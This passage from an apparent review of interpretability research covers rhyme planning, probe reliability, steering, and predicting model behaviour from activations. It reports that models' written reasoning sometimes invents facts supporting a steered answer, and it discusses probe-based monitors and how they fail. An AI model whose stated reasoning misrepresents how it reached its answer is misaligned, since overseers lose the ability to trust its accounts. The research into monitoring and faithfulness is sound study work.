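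The features for a planned rhyme also influenced the words leading up to it. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line that led to "habit" instead. In a random sample of 25 poems, they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time. But they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not have planned the rhymes in the others, or the researchers' feature dictionary may have lacked features for the planned words.

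In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the carrot example in Claude Opus 4.6 with a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into English and back. The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, and turned the edit into a steering vector. With enough steering, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

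The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter most at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction was imperfect. The result confirms that the activation at the line break affects the rhyme in a newer model. The lower success rate does not show that Opus plans less than Haiku, because the two experiments used different methods and one covered a single couplet.

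Studies of open models suggest that larger models plan more, but the studies measure different things. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a word as planned only if the model's representation of it causes the model to write that word later and also shapes the words before it. Among Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, those that planned represented a word such as "accountant" early enough to choose "an" over "a". In couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

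One test in *Where's the Plan?* (2026) checks only whether a probe can read the rhyme in advance. In Gemma 3, the probe did better at the line break than at the first word of the next line, and this gap grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that even the smallest models it tested did some planning, and that steering could change the planned rhyme. Probes can therefore often read a rhyme early, but there is less evidence that the rhyme organises the whole line.

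### Which process decides the answer?

A procedure and a shortcut can both contribute to the same answer in a model, as grammar and surface cues may do. In the Dallas example, the two-step path and the shortcut both favour "Austin", so a correct answer doesn't show how much each contributed. To tell their effects apart, we need inputs for which the two favour different answers.

Research on quantity comparison comes closest to predicting how a model will answer on such inputs. A regression on which number and which unit was larger explained about three-quarters of the variation in one model's preferences on new close comparisons. But it had to be fitted to 20,000 of that model's earlier answers, and it covers only this type of question.

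Errors in arithmetic have been harder to predict. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 it got wrong, to test their suspicion that the model fails when too few heuristics apply. The problems it got wrong had more applicable heuristic neurons on average, but those neurons added slightly less to the score of the correct answer. Measuring that contribution requires running the model on the problem and knowing the correct answer, so it explains failures only after the fact.

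Lindsey and colleagues say that their tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are successes. The known examples are therefore a poor guide to how often models use procedures.

Reasoning in writing can change how much a model relies on a procedure rather than shortcuts. Sasaki and colleagues looked at sample answers from a Qwen3 model trained to reason in writing before it answers. When comparing quantities, the model often converted the units explicitly, sometimes in both directions. On easy comparisons, it sometimes just noted that one quantity was much larger. These were only a few examples, but they show that findings about answers produced in one step may not carry over to a model that writes out its work.

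### Open theorems and easy questions

By late 2026, AI systems were proving long-standing conjectures but still made mistakes on questions most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contrasts formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem and a formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis with failures at tasks such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam above them.

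Eighteen models answered 544 questions, arranged in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and all the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8%. By design, the benchmark includes questions built from ones that at least one model had failed, so it doesn't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general.

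This drop alone does not show that a model uses shortcuts, because a model that followed a sound procedure but occasionally slipped would also lose consistency. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are random, it will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. To identify a shortcut, researchers would need to trace the model's computation or show that a particular change to the question reliably causes the error, as conflicting number and unit cues did.

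A model can also be highly capable without being fully reliable, because tasks differ in how often it must succeed. A search for a proof needs only one success, and a proof checker can reject the failed attempts. Someone who relies on a model for routine work needs nearly every attempt to succeed, and often has no comparable check.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers, so most of these failures had little to do with the text-based mechanisms that researchers have traced. Additional reasoning helped far less on visual questions than on text and symbolic ones, perhaps because writing out more steps can't correct a detail that the model misread in the image.

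## Does information that can be read from a model drive what it does?

Information that a probe can read from a model sometimes drives the model's behaviour, but the probe's accuracy does not show when. Editing a direction that a probe can read sometimes changes the model's output as expected. In other cases, probes read a property almost perfectly, but edits along the same direction have no detectable effect. Usama and Chang found partly readable information about correctness in several models, but removing it changed few answers.

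### Why a successful probe is not enough

A probe can predict a property from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that property to reach its answer. The probe may have learned the property itself, because activations usually identify the current word and a flexible probe can memorise a label for each word. The property may only be correlated with what causes the answer. Or the model may compute the property in one layer and not use it in later ones.

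*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tested for memorisation by giving each word a random part of speech that stayed the same in every sentence. A probe could learn these labels only by memorising them. On activations from ELMo, an older recurrent language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so memorisation could explain most of its accuracy on the real ones.

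*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such control tasks don't resemble language, because they give a word the same label in every sentence, while a real word like "love" can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. Later researchers adapted control tasks to test for other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles labels only among activations from the same position in a model's written reasoning, so that recognising the position gives a probe no advantage over the control.

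Networks also encode properties that their training task does not reward. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences. Tense could not help with this task, but probes still identified it in new sentences with 78% to 83% accuracy. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with.

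Removing information about a property from a model tests whether its later layers need that information. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe to predict a property from BERT's representations, removed the directions the probe used, and repeated this until no probe could predict the property better than guessing. Removing parts of speech lowered BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94% to 62%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 90%. A probe could identify the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, but removing that information did not reduce BERT's word-prediction accuracy. Across six properties, the probe's accuracy was unrelated to how much removing the property reduced word-prediction accuracy.

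Even this result depends on whether BERT can see the word it has to predict, as it could in these tests. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, compared with about 0.3 for removing random directions.

Removing a property can also leave some of it behind or damage other properties. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports that probes used correlated features even in a set-up designed to favour learning the concept alone. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods on BERT and found none reliable at every layer. Methods that replaced one value with another, such as singular with plural, were much more reliable than removal.

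### Reading and steering during training

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested at what point in training a readable direction becomes useful for steering. The study covered six Pythia models (160 million to 12 billion parameters) at eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to 143,000. Its four families of tasks tested whether a model could give an answer in the required format, ignore distracting cues, override a learned expectation, and resist interference from related but wrong material.

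For each of the 192 combinations of model, checkpoint and task family, Xun measured three quantities:

1. The AUROC of a linear probe that reads the target variable from the residual stream.
2. The AUROC of the model's own answer score, which is the score of the designated answer token minus the highest score of any other token.
3. The average change e in the answer score after adding a vector of length 1 along the probe's direction.

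Xun compared the third quantity with the effects of random vectors of the same length at the same place:

z = (e − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the random effects. A value between −2 and 2 counts as no effect beyond chance.

The probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.990 in every model from step 1,000 onwards. The models' answers improved much more slowly, and the edits still had no clear effect at the end of training. The table shows the four models for which Xun reports all output scores.

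| Model | Output AUROC, step 1,000 | Output AUROC, step 143,000 | Edit effect z, step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.647 | 0.711 | +0.97 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.534 | 0.968 | −0.56 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.569 | 0.896 | +0.45 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.524 | 0.909 | −0.56 |

The edit had no effect beyond chance in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. It helped in one, the 12B model at step 8,000, but the benefit had disappeared by step 16,000. In the other four, pushing towards the answer made it less likely. About two of the 48 results would fall outside the range expected by chance even if the edit had no effect, but all four harmful results were among the 12 from the first 2,000 steps, which is harder to attribute to chance.

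Xun fixed the measurements and decision rules in advance, but the results for both preregistered hypotheses were indeterminate. For the hypothesis about how the onset of steerability changes with model size, the estimated slope was 0.24, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.60 to 0.87. For the hypothesis about progress during training, only three of the six models showed a clear trend. Xun's explanation that reading, answering and steering develop on separate schedules is therefore post hoc.

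A replication on OLMo-2 found the same pattern with smaller effects. It included only two model sizes, and Xun's rules capped the verdict at "weak" for fewer than three sizes.

Xun concludes that models become readable before they become steerable. But the probe scores were already nearly perfect at the first checkpoint, so steerability could hardly have come first. Xun also reports no probe on an untrained model or on the words of the prompt alone. The target may have been easy to read from the prompt, in which case the score of 0.990 is weak evidence of what the models had learned.

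### What adding one vector can show

For a small edit, the change in the answer score is approximately

Δs ≈ λ (g · ŵ)

where λ is the length of the added vector, ŵ is the probe's direction, and g lists how much the score changes when each number in the activation changes slightly. An effect near zero means that g and ŵ are nearly at right angles, but it does not mean that the model ignores the property.

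Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, z + n and n, where z is the property of interest and n is something unrelated. A probe can read z perfectly by subtracting the second number from the first. Later layers might add the two numbers to get z + 2n, so z affects the output. Pushing the activation along the probe's direction raises the first number and lowers the second by the same amount, so the sum and the output stay the same. A real increase in z would raise only the first number, which would change the output.

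Xun's result is therefore good evidence that, in these tasks, a direction that works for reading can't be assumed to work for steering. It is weaker evidence that the models did not use the information, because they could also have copies of it at other tokens or layers, which an edit at a single place would leave intact.

The size of the edit matters too. The largest effect of a length-1 edit in the study was 0.016, which changes the odds between the answer and its closest rival by only 1.6%. In the two largest models, the median effect of a random edit was larger than this. Xun reports that stronger edits also had no effect where the standard edit had none, but does not give their strengths.

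Xun's proposed mechanism has a similar weakness. The typical size of the activation along the probe's direction grew as much as 57-fold during training, and the effect of the edit was below 0.11% of that size in the three largest models at the end of training. Xun infers that later layers increasingly ignore the property. But the edit always had the same length, so this percentage would shrink as the activations grew even if the later layers remained equally sensitive.

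An edit that changes the output shows that the direction can influence it, but not that the effect is specific. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model represented complying with a user and agreeing on the facts in separate subspaces, and adding one vector computed from both kinds of case could not target either separately. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), by contrast, adding a readable direction reliably changed the language in which several models wrote, although the best layer varied and removing the direction did not erase all information about the language.

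### Splitting a truth probe into features

A probe's direction can combine information the model uses with information it does not. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) separated the two in Gemma 2 9B. They instructed the model to answer factual true-or-false questions incorrectly, and examined a probe that distinguished true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

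The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features. If w is the probe's weight vector, d_i the direction of feature i and f_i its strength, the probe's reading is approximately

w · h ≈ Σ_i f_i (w · d_i)

One ranking ordered the features by the size of w · d_i, which measures how closely each one aligns with the probe. A second ordered them by how strongly small changes in each feature affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both.

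Tiwari and colleagues then removed features from the activation and counted how often the answer changed. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% of answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6%, compared with 1% for random features. The gap between shared and probe-only features was narrower when the researchers chose the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half. In that test, removing shared features changed 12.2% of answers and removing probe-only features changed 8.5%.

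Removing the whole probe direction changed 18% of answers, so this direction was causal, unlike most of those in Xun's study. But the removals did not make the model more honest. In one test, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False", only four changed the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

Ranking features only by alignment with the probe leaves out how active they are. When the researchers instead chose 16 features by their contribution to the probe's reading, removing them changed 17.6% of answers. A probe can therefore help find causal features if researchers account for how active the features are. The study covers one layer of one model, so it is unclear how often this works.

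### Repairing mistakes about the prompt

Stronger edits can succeed in Pythia too. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave models a list of eight pairs such as "lock: balance", followed by random tokens and a question about one of the pairs. When the models answered incorrectly, a linear probe still identified the right answer 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight. The probe's answer also changed when the question changed but the list did not, so the probe was not simply detecting which words were present.

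Whenever the probe and the model disagreed, the researchers added a vector half as long as the activation, pointing from the average activation for the model's answer to the average for the probe's answer. In a version with six pairs, this raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by an average of 17 percentage points and by 43 in Pythia 1.4B. Random vectors of the same length corrected far fewer mistakes. But in DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, even steering towards the known right answer corrected only 18% of mistakes.

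Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, repeated the repair at earlier checkpoints. The table shows how many of Pythia 1.4B's mistakes each edit corrected. For these edits, they took the directions from the probe's weights, as Xun did.

| Training step | Mistakes | Steering to the right answer | Steering to the probe's answer | Random direction |
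|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |

When the probe's answer is right, the two steering edits are identical, so any difference between them can only come from mistakes where the probe was also wrong. At step 8,000 the difference is 183 mistakes, so the probe must have been wrong on at least 61% of the mistakes. Yet steering towards the right answer already corrected 80% of them. So in this task, researchers could steer the answer before they could read it reliably, which is the reverse of Xun's order.

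Directions based on probe weights worked here, which suggests that Xun's null results come partly from the tasks or from the small edits. This result doesn't show that Pythia normally uses these directions, because a large edit can also add information that the model wasn't using.

When a probe is right and the model is wrong, the output layer may still contain the information. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a simple example. Suppose a model always gives answer A a score of 0, and gives answer B a score of −1 when B is right and −2 when A is right. The model always chooses A, but B's score still shows which answer is right.

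To test whether information in Pythia 1.4B's final activations is lost in its answer scores, the researchers trained one classifier on each. On the fully trained model's mistakes, the classifier trained on activations did not do detectably better. Both classifiers were right less than 20% of the time and had only 20 training examples per answer, so the test could have missed a real difference.

### The output layer learns on its own schedule

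The unembedding matrix, which turns the final activation into scores, also has to learn. A token's score is ℓ = h · w, where w is the token's row in the matrix. Between two checkpoints, the score changes by

Δℓ = Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

A model can start giving the right answer because its activations changed, because the matrix that converts them into next-word scores changed, or because both did. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes by combining activations from one checkpoint with the matrix from another. For example, when Pythia 1B's activation after "The keys to the cabinet" at step 1,000 is combined with the matrix from the same step, "is" scores higher than "are". When the same activation is combined with the matrix from the end of training, the correct "are" scores higher.

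In Pythia 6.9B, a linear probe identified almost perfectly by training step 512 whether the subject was singular or plural. The model's choice between verb forms was still at chance, including with any matrix from an intermediate checkpoint. He and colleagues, unlike Xun, also tested probes on the prompt's tokens and on random numbers. Both performed near chance, so the original probe was detecting something the model had computed.

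The matrix changed most between about steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through Pythia's training. To test whether how fast it learns matters, the researchers trained models with 31 million parameters that differed only in the matrix's learning rate. With a higher rate, the gap between what a probe could read and what the model could express closed sooner, though all the models' final losses were within 0.06 of one another. This is causal evidence about when the gap closes, but it comes from one training run per setting on very small models.

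A slow output layer can explain only the earliest part of Xun's gap. The 12B model's output AUROC was still 0.561 at step 8,000, long after the largest changes to the matrix. The weak effect of the edits at step 143,000 also needs another explanation.

### Monitoring and control

A probe used as a monitor can predict a failure even if the property it reads doesn't cause that failure, just as a barometer predicts rain without causing it. But the property must reliably accompany the failure, including when people use the monitor.

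Further training can make a probe less accurate. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed a version of OLMo 3 7B during reinforcement learning on code. A probe fitted before this training fell from 86.4% to 71.4% accuracy, while probes refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 79.2%. A probe used as a monitor therefore needs to be retested after each update to the model.

A probe can also learn a correlation that holds only in data like its training set. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen 2.5 7B to recognise medical messages that described a hazard. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.982, while the model's own replies identified only 45% of the hazards. But 132 of the 144 hazards were in cases written by a doctor, and most of the harmless messages came from real patients. A probe that recognised only the source of a message would have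 an AUROC of about 0.83. The 0.982 and the 45% also can't be compared directly, because AUROC measures how well the probe ranks hazardous messages above harmless ones, while the 45% depends on the model's threshold for calling a message hazardous.

Controlling a model with information read from it requires an intervention that works. The best steering method that Basu and colleagues tried on Qwen corrected 19 of the 79 hazards the model had missed, but made it miss four of the 65 it had caught. At a lower strength, steering corrected five, and steering along a random direction corrected seven. The steering vector was also only moderately aligned with the direction that separated hazards from harmless messages, so these results don't show what steering along that direction would do.

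Researchers are looking for measurements that predict which edits will succeed, but for now they need to compare each edit with a random one and count the correct answers it makes wrong. Both checks revealed problems in Basu and colleagues' tests on Steerling-8B, a model built to compute its answers through named medical concepts. Suppressing 20 concepts related to the hazard corrected 17 of the 85 hazards the model had missed, while suppressing random concepts corrected 26. Suppressing the related concepts also made the model miss 25 of the 47 hazards it had caught.

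## Can a model's behaviour be predicted from its activations before it answers?

Researchers can predict some of a model's behaviour before it writes its first token. A linear probe on the prompt's activations can often predict whether the model will refuse a request or which option it will choose, but it is less reliable at predicting whether a long answer will be correct. Some of this behaviour can be predicted from the prompt's wording alone, and few studies measure how much. When new inputs differ from those used to fit the probe, it is more reliable to check whether the model has computed the intermediate results that normally lead it to the right answer.

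### Probes on the prompt

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, gave Llama 3.1 8B questions with two options and asked it to explain its reasoning before choosing. They trained a linear probe on the activation at the last token of the prompt, in layer 18 of 32, to predict which option the model would choose, whether or not that option was correct.

The probe predicts the model's behaviour only when its confidence reaches a threshold. Using separate validation prompts, Ashok and May chose the lowest threshold for which at least 90% of the predictions at or above it matched the model's behaviour. For example, if the probe were at least 80% confident on 60 of 200 validation prompts, and 54 of those 60 predictions were right, a threshold of 80% would meet the target.

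Using probes' confident predictions in place of written explanations saved an average of 65% of the computation across 27 text classification datasets, and accuracy fell by at most 1.4%. Probes trained only on other datasets saved 81%, with an average accuracy loss of 2.3%.

The same method worked to varying degrees for other behaviours. On a set of malicious and harmless requests, Ashok and May's probe predicted whether the model would refuse for over 83% of prompts, and over 90% of those predictions were right. For unanswerable questions, it was about as accurate but made predictions for only 15% of prompts in one dataset and 44% in another. It made predictions for about 4% of prompts when the task was to predict whether the model would be confident in its answer. It did little better than chance at predicting whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question wrongly. The abstract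 of *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* also reports that a warning system built on the probes reduced jailbreaking by 91%.

Ashok and May describe the error rate as provably bounded. The bound comes from conformal prediction, which uses validation examples to choose a set of plausible labels for each new input. For a permitted error rate ε, it guarantees that

Pr[the set contains the right label] ≥ 1 − ε

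The guarantee requires the new prompts to be exchangeable with the validation prompts, which roughly means that both come from the same source in no particular order. It also applies to all prompts together, including those the probe skips, and counts an empty set as an error. If the probe skips most prompts, the guarantee therefore can't ensure that 90% of its predictions are right. When the probe predicted whether the model would break a required JSON format, its accuracy was as low as 84% on one dataset, below the 90% target.

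The study compares its probes with chance, but not with a classifier given only the text. Many malicious requests are easy to recognise from their wording, so such a classifier might predict refusals nearly as well as the probes.

### Predicting features of the whole response

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used small non-linear probes to predict six features of a response from the prompt's activations: its length, the number of reasoning steps, the animal the model would add to a story, the option it would choose after an explanation, whether that option would be correct, and whether it would judge a factual statement correctly.

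The probes beat random guessing on all six, including when they were tested on a different dataset for the same task, such as a different collection of stories from the one used in training. Within each of four model families, with models of up to 72 billion parameters, larger models' responses were more predictable.

Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers. The estimates of models without instruction tuning had almost no correlation with the actual lengths, and those of tuned models were only slightly better, while the probes did much better than both. This shows that the models could not report all the information in their activations, but that information may also be in the text. For example, a request for an essay usually leads to a longer answer than a request for a date, and a story about a pond makes a frog more likely.

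In these experiments the models always chose the most probable next token, so the prompt fully determined the response. In principle, a good enough predictor could predict that response from the prompt alone. Testing whether activations make the prediction easier therefore requires a baseline that reads only the prompt.

Dong and colleagues call their finding "response planning", but they leave open whether the information in the activations affects what the model writes. The rhyme experiments on Claude are better evidence of planning, because changing the planned word changed the line Claude wrote.

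### How much the text alone reveals

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) included two baselines that use only the text in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*. One counts the words in the question. The other, TF-IDF, gives more weight to words that are frequent in this question but rare in others. The table shows the AUROC for predicting whether a model will solve a problem. For code, a problem counts as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeds.

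| Model and task | Linear probe | TF-IDF | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, mathematics | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, mathematics | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, mathematics | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, code | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |

Activations clearly helped for the two models specialised in mathematics. For the general Qwen model, question length was a better predictor than the probe. On code, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.91, but this was only 0.05 above the score from a weighted list of words.

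TF-IDF is also a weak baseline, because it ignores word order and doesn't capture what a problem requires. A stronger test would be to train another language model to predict success from the text. Part of what the probes detect is probably general difficulty, which any capable reader could estimate. Probes on the same activations predicted how hard school students had found a problem with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.40 to 0.64 for the models' own success rates.

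However, part of the signal seems specific to the model. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the probe's estimates predicted failures better than the students' difficulty scores.

Even imperfect predictions can save money. Lugoloobi and colleagues sent each problem to the model with the highest value of

p̂ − λc

where p̂ is the probe's estimate that the model will succeed, c is the model's cost, and λ sets how much cost matters. On the MATH benchmark, this matched the accuracy of the most expensive option at about 70% lower cost.

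### Counterfactual simulation, step by step

Huang and colleagues start from a known mechanism and test whether the model still uses it on new inputs, instead of fitting a correctness probe to examples of right and wrong answers. In one of their tasks, PriceTag, the model answers questions such as "Does the following item cost between $5.00 and $10.00? Item: $7.50."

Their hypothesis has two intermediate results. P is true if the item costs more than the lower bound, and Q is true if it costs less than the upper bound. The model should answer "yes" only if both are true. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they located P in layers 8 to 10 and Q in layers 11 and 12, at the token for the whole-number part of the item's price.

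Counterfactual simulation then works as follows:

1. The researchers collect questions in dollars that the model answers correctly, called the verified set. They use distributed alignment search on pairs of these questions to find a subspace for each variable.
2. They give the model a new question, perhaps with a different currency sign, and record its answer and its activations. If the answer is "yes" and the model used the mechanism, P must be true.
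3. They choose a verified question for which P is false and Q is true, such as an item costing $3 and a range of $5 to $10. The model normally answers "no". They replace the P part of its activation with the P part from the new question, which should change the answer to "yes".
4. They repeat the swap with k verified questions, and test Q in the same way.

In its simplest form, the score for a variable is the share of swaps that give the expected answer:

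score = (1/k) Σ_i [answer after swap i = expected answer]

If nine of ten swaps give "yes", the score is 0.9, and the method predicts that the model's original answer was probably right. The verified questions contain different numbers, so a high score means that the variable determines the answer in many settings.

This method can check an answer only after the model has produced it, and it takes about k times as much computation as answering the question.

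Value probing avoids the repeated runs and can work on the prompt alone. The researchers train a linear classifier on the verified set to read the value of P from its subspace. For a new question, the score is the probability of the more likely value:

score = max(Pr[P is true], Pr[P is false])

A score of 0.98 suggests the model has computed P clearly. A score of 0.55 means the activation lies close to the boundary between true and false, so the model is more likely to make a mistake. Neither method needs examples of wrong answers for training, which is useful when errors are rare.

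Value probing measures how clear an intermediate result is, not whether it is right. If the model clearly represents P as true when P is false, the score will still be high. Counterfactual simulation can miss the same error if the researchers infer the expected value of P from the model's answer. Huang and colleagues also allow researchers to infer it from the question, but that requires solving part of the problem, so the method then uses information that the model's confidence score isn't based on.

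### Five tasks and ten shifts

Huang and colleagues tested the methods on five tasks. They fitted each predictor on ordinary prompts and then tested it on two kinds of changed prompts, which they chose because the changes lowered the model's accuracy without altering the task.

| Task | What the model has to do | First shift (accuracy) | Second shift (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag | Judge whether a price is in a range | Different currency sign (96% to 91%) | Typos (96% to 80%) |
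| Indirect object identification | Find the name that is not repeated | Names in Chinese (98% to 83%) | New wording (98% to 71%) |
| RAVEL | Name the country a city is in | Different language (90% to 86%) | Different examples in the prompt (90% to 78%) |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | New option labels (65% to 60%) | Misleading extra option (65% to 55%) |
| UnlearnHP | Follow an instruction not to answer questions about Harry Potter | Longer passages (97% to 96%) | New wording (97% to 92%) |

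Each test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten shifted settings and raised the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. The next table compares the methods on two of the tasks before and after a shift. The confidence score is based on the probabilities of the first tokens in the answer.

| Method | Prices in dollars | Different currency | US names | Chinese names |
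|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.935 | 0.767 |
| Correctness probe, last prompt token | 0.955 | 0.627 | 0.822 | 0.607 |
| Correctness probe, causal variable | 0.955 | 0.693 | 0.914 | 0.806 |
| Value probing | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.804 | 0.611 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

An ordinary correctness probe did better than counterfactual simulation on prices in dollars, but the probe lost most of its advantage over guessing when only the currency sign changed.

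### Why some features survive a shift

A correctness probe can rely on features that the model doesn't use. For example, the model might make more mistakes on prices that split into unusual tokens. A probe could learn to recognise those tokens, but their link to mistakes may disappear when the currency sign changes. The task requires comparing the price with both bounds in any currency, so if the model still solves it systematically, it must still compute something like P and Q.

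Huang and colleagues found support for this explanation when they compared features at many locations in the model. On ordinary prompts, features at many of these locations predicted whether the model would answer correctly, but few still did when the prompts shifted. Those few were mostly features that affected the model's answers.

A probe can still fail on new kinds of input even when it reads a causal feature. The score of a correctness probe on the causal variable fell from 0.955 to 0.693 when the currency changed. The probe used the right part of the activation, but it had learned its boundary between right and wrong from questions in dollars. Counterfactual simulation doesn't need such a boundary, because it directly tests whether the rest of the model can use the variable. Value probing also relies on a learned boundary, and a linear classifier can be very confident about activations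 far from its training data. This may explain why value probing did worse than the model's own confidence on Chinese names.

Some representations in early layers are poor predictors of whether the model's answer is correct, even though swapping them can reliably change that answer. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these early results easily, whether or not it later makes a mistake.

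Counterfactual simulation had its largest advantage over confidence scores when the shift reduced the model's accuracy the most. In one version of the RAVEL task, the prompt contained two example cities from the same country. With examples from Vietnam, the model's accuracy barely changed, and the best confidence score did as well as counterfactual simulation (AUROC of 0.933 and 0.932). With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell from 90% to 72%, and the best confidence score had an AUROC of 0.739, compared with 0.931 for counterfactual simulation.

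### Where the method fails

Counterfactual simulation requires researchers to know at least part of the mechanism. MMLU covers subjects from abstract algebra to international law, and the only mechanism its questions clearly share is the selection of an option. On ordinary MMLU questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785, slightly below confidence, which scored 0.810. When the questions included a misleading extra option, counterfactual simulation scored 0.810 and confidence scored 0.770. Knowing how a model selects an option can help researchers detect errors in that selection, but it can't reveal errors in subject matter, such as a mistake in algebra.

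Confidence also did better than counterfactual simulation on the longer Harry Potter passages, scoring 0.931 against 0.860. There, the probabilities of the words that named the book were already a good predictor of whether the model would break its instruction.

The evidence on model size is limited. On ordinary RAVEL questions, counterfactual simulation reached 0.877 for a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, compared with 0.649 for the best confidence score. Huang and colleagues did not run the method on a 70-billion-parameter model because it required too much computation.

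All five tasks also have short or easily checked answers. A long proof or a software task may involve hundreds of intermediate results, and researchers would have to identify the important ones before applying this method.

### When a model reasons before it answers

Long reasoning might make behaviour harder to predict, since the model can discover or correct something after it has read the prompt. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this with GPT-OSS-20B, which has three reasoning settings. The AUROC figures below are for predicting whether the most common of five answers is correct. The rank correlations are for predicting how often the model succeeds on a separate set of competition problems.

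| Measure | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 86.6% | 91.4% | 92.0% |
| AUROC, linear probe | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| AUROC, TF-IDF | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Rank correlation, linear probe | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Rank correlation, TF-IDF | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

They conclude that more reasoning makes the model's chance of success harder to read from its activations. But the text baseline declined too, and the probe's advantage over it in rank correlation hardly changed, from 0.16 at the low setting to 0.15 at the high one. Much of the decline may have happened because success rates vary less when a model solves nearly every problem, which leaves less for any method to predict.

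The AUROC figures are also noisy. They are averages over three benchmarks, one of which, AIME 2025, has only 30 problems. At the high setting the model solved 93.3% of them, so the AIME AUROC depends on how the probe ranked two failures.

For some tasks, reasoning changes the answer very little. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared forecasts from the model EF-32B with and without written reasoning. The model's stated confidence was much the same, and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. Reasoning mainly increased the probability of the answer that was already most likely. In such cases, a probe on the prompt's activations should predict the answer well. Those activations should contain less information about the answer when the model has to work through the problem to find it.

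A model's activations before it starts reasoning can also influence its final answer. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), linear probes predicted the model's final answer before it began to reason, and steering along the probes' directions changed that answer. When steering led to a wrong answer, the written reasoning sometimes included invented facts that supported it. In other cases, the reasoning did not lead to the answer the model gave.

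Activations from before an answer can indicate what a model usually does without indicating when it will do otherwise. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) studied a question on which an open model gave the same kind of wrong answer in 85% to 100% of runs. The activations indicated the usual wrong answer even in the rare runs that ended correctly. The paper describes this evidence as preliminary. Its method used a second model, an "oracle", to answer questions about the activations, and rewording those questions alone raised the number of known cases it detected from 2 of 16 to 11 of 16.

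### From behaviour back to geometry

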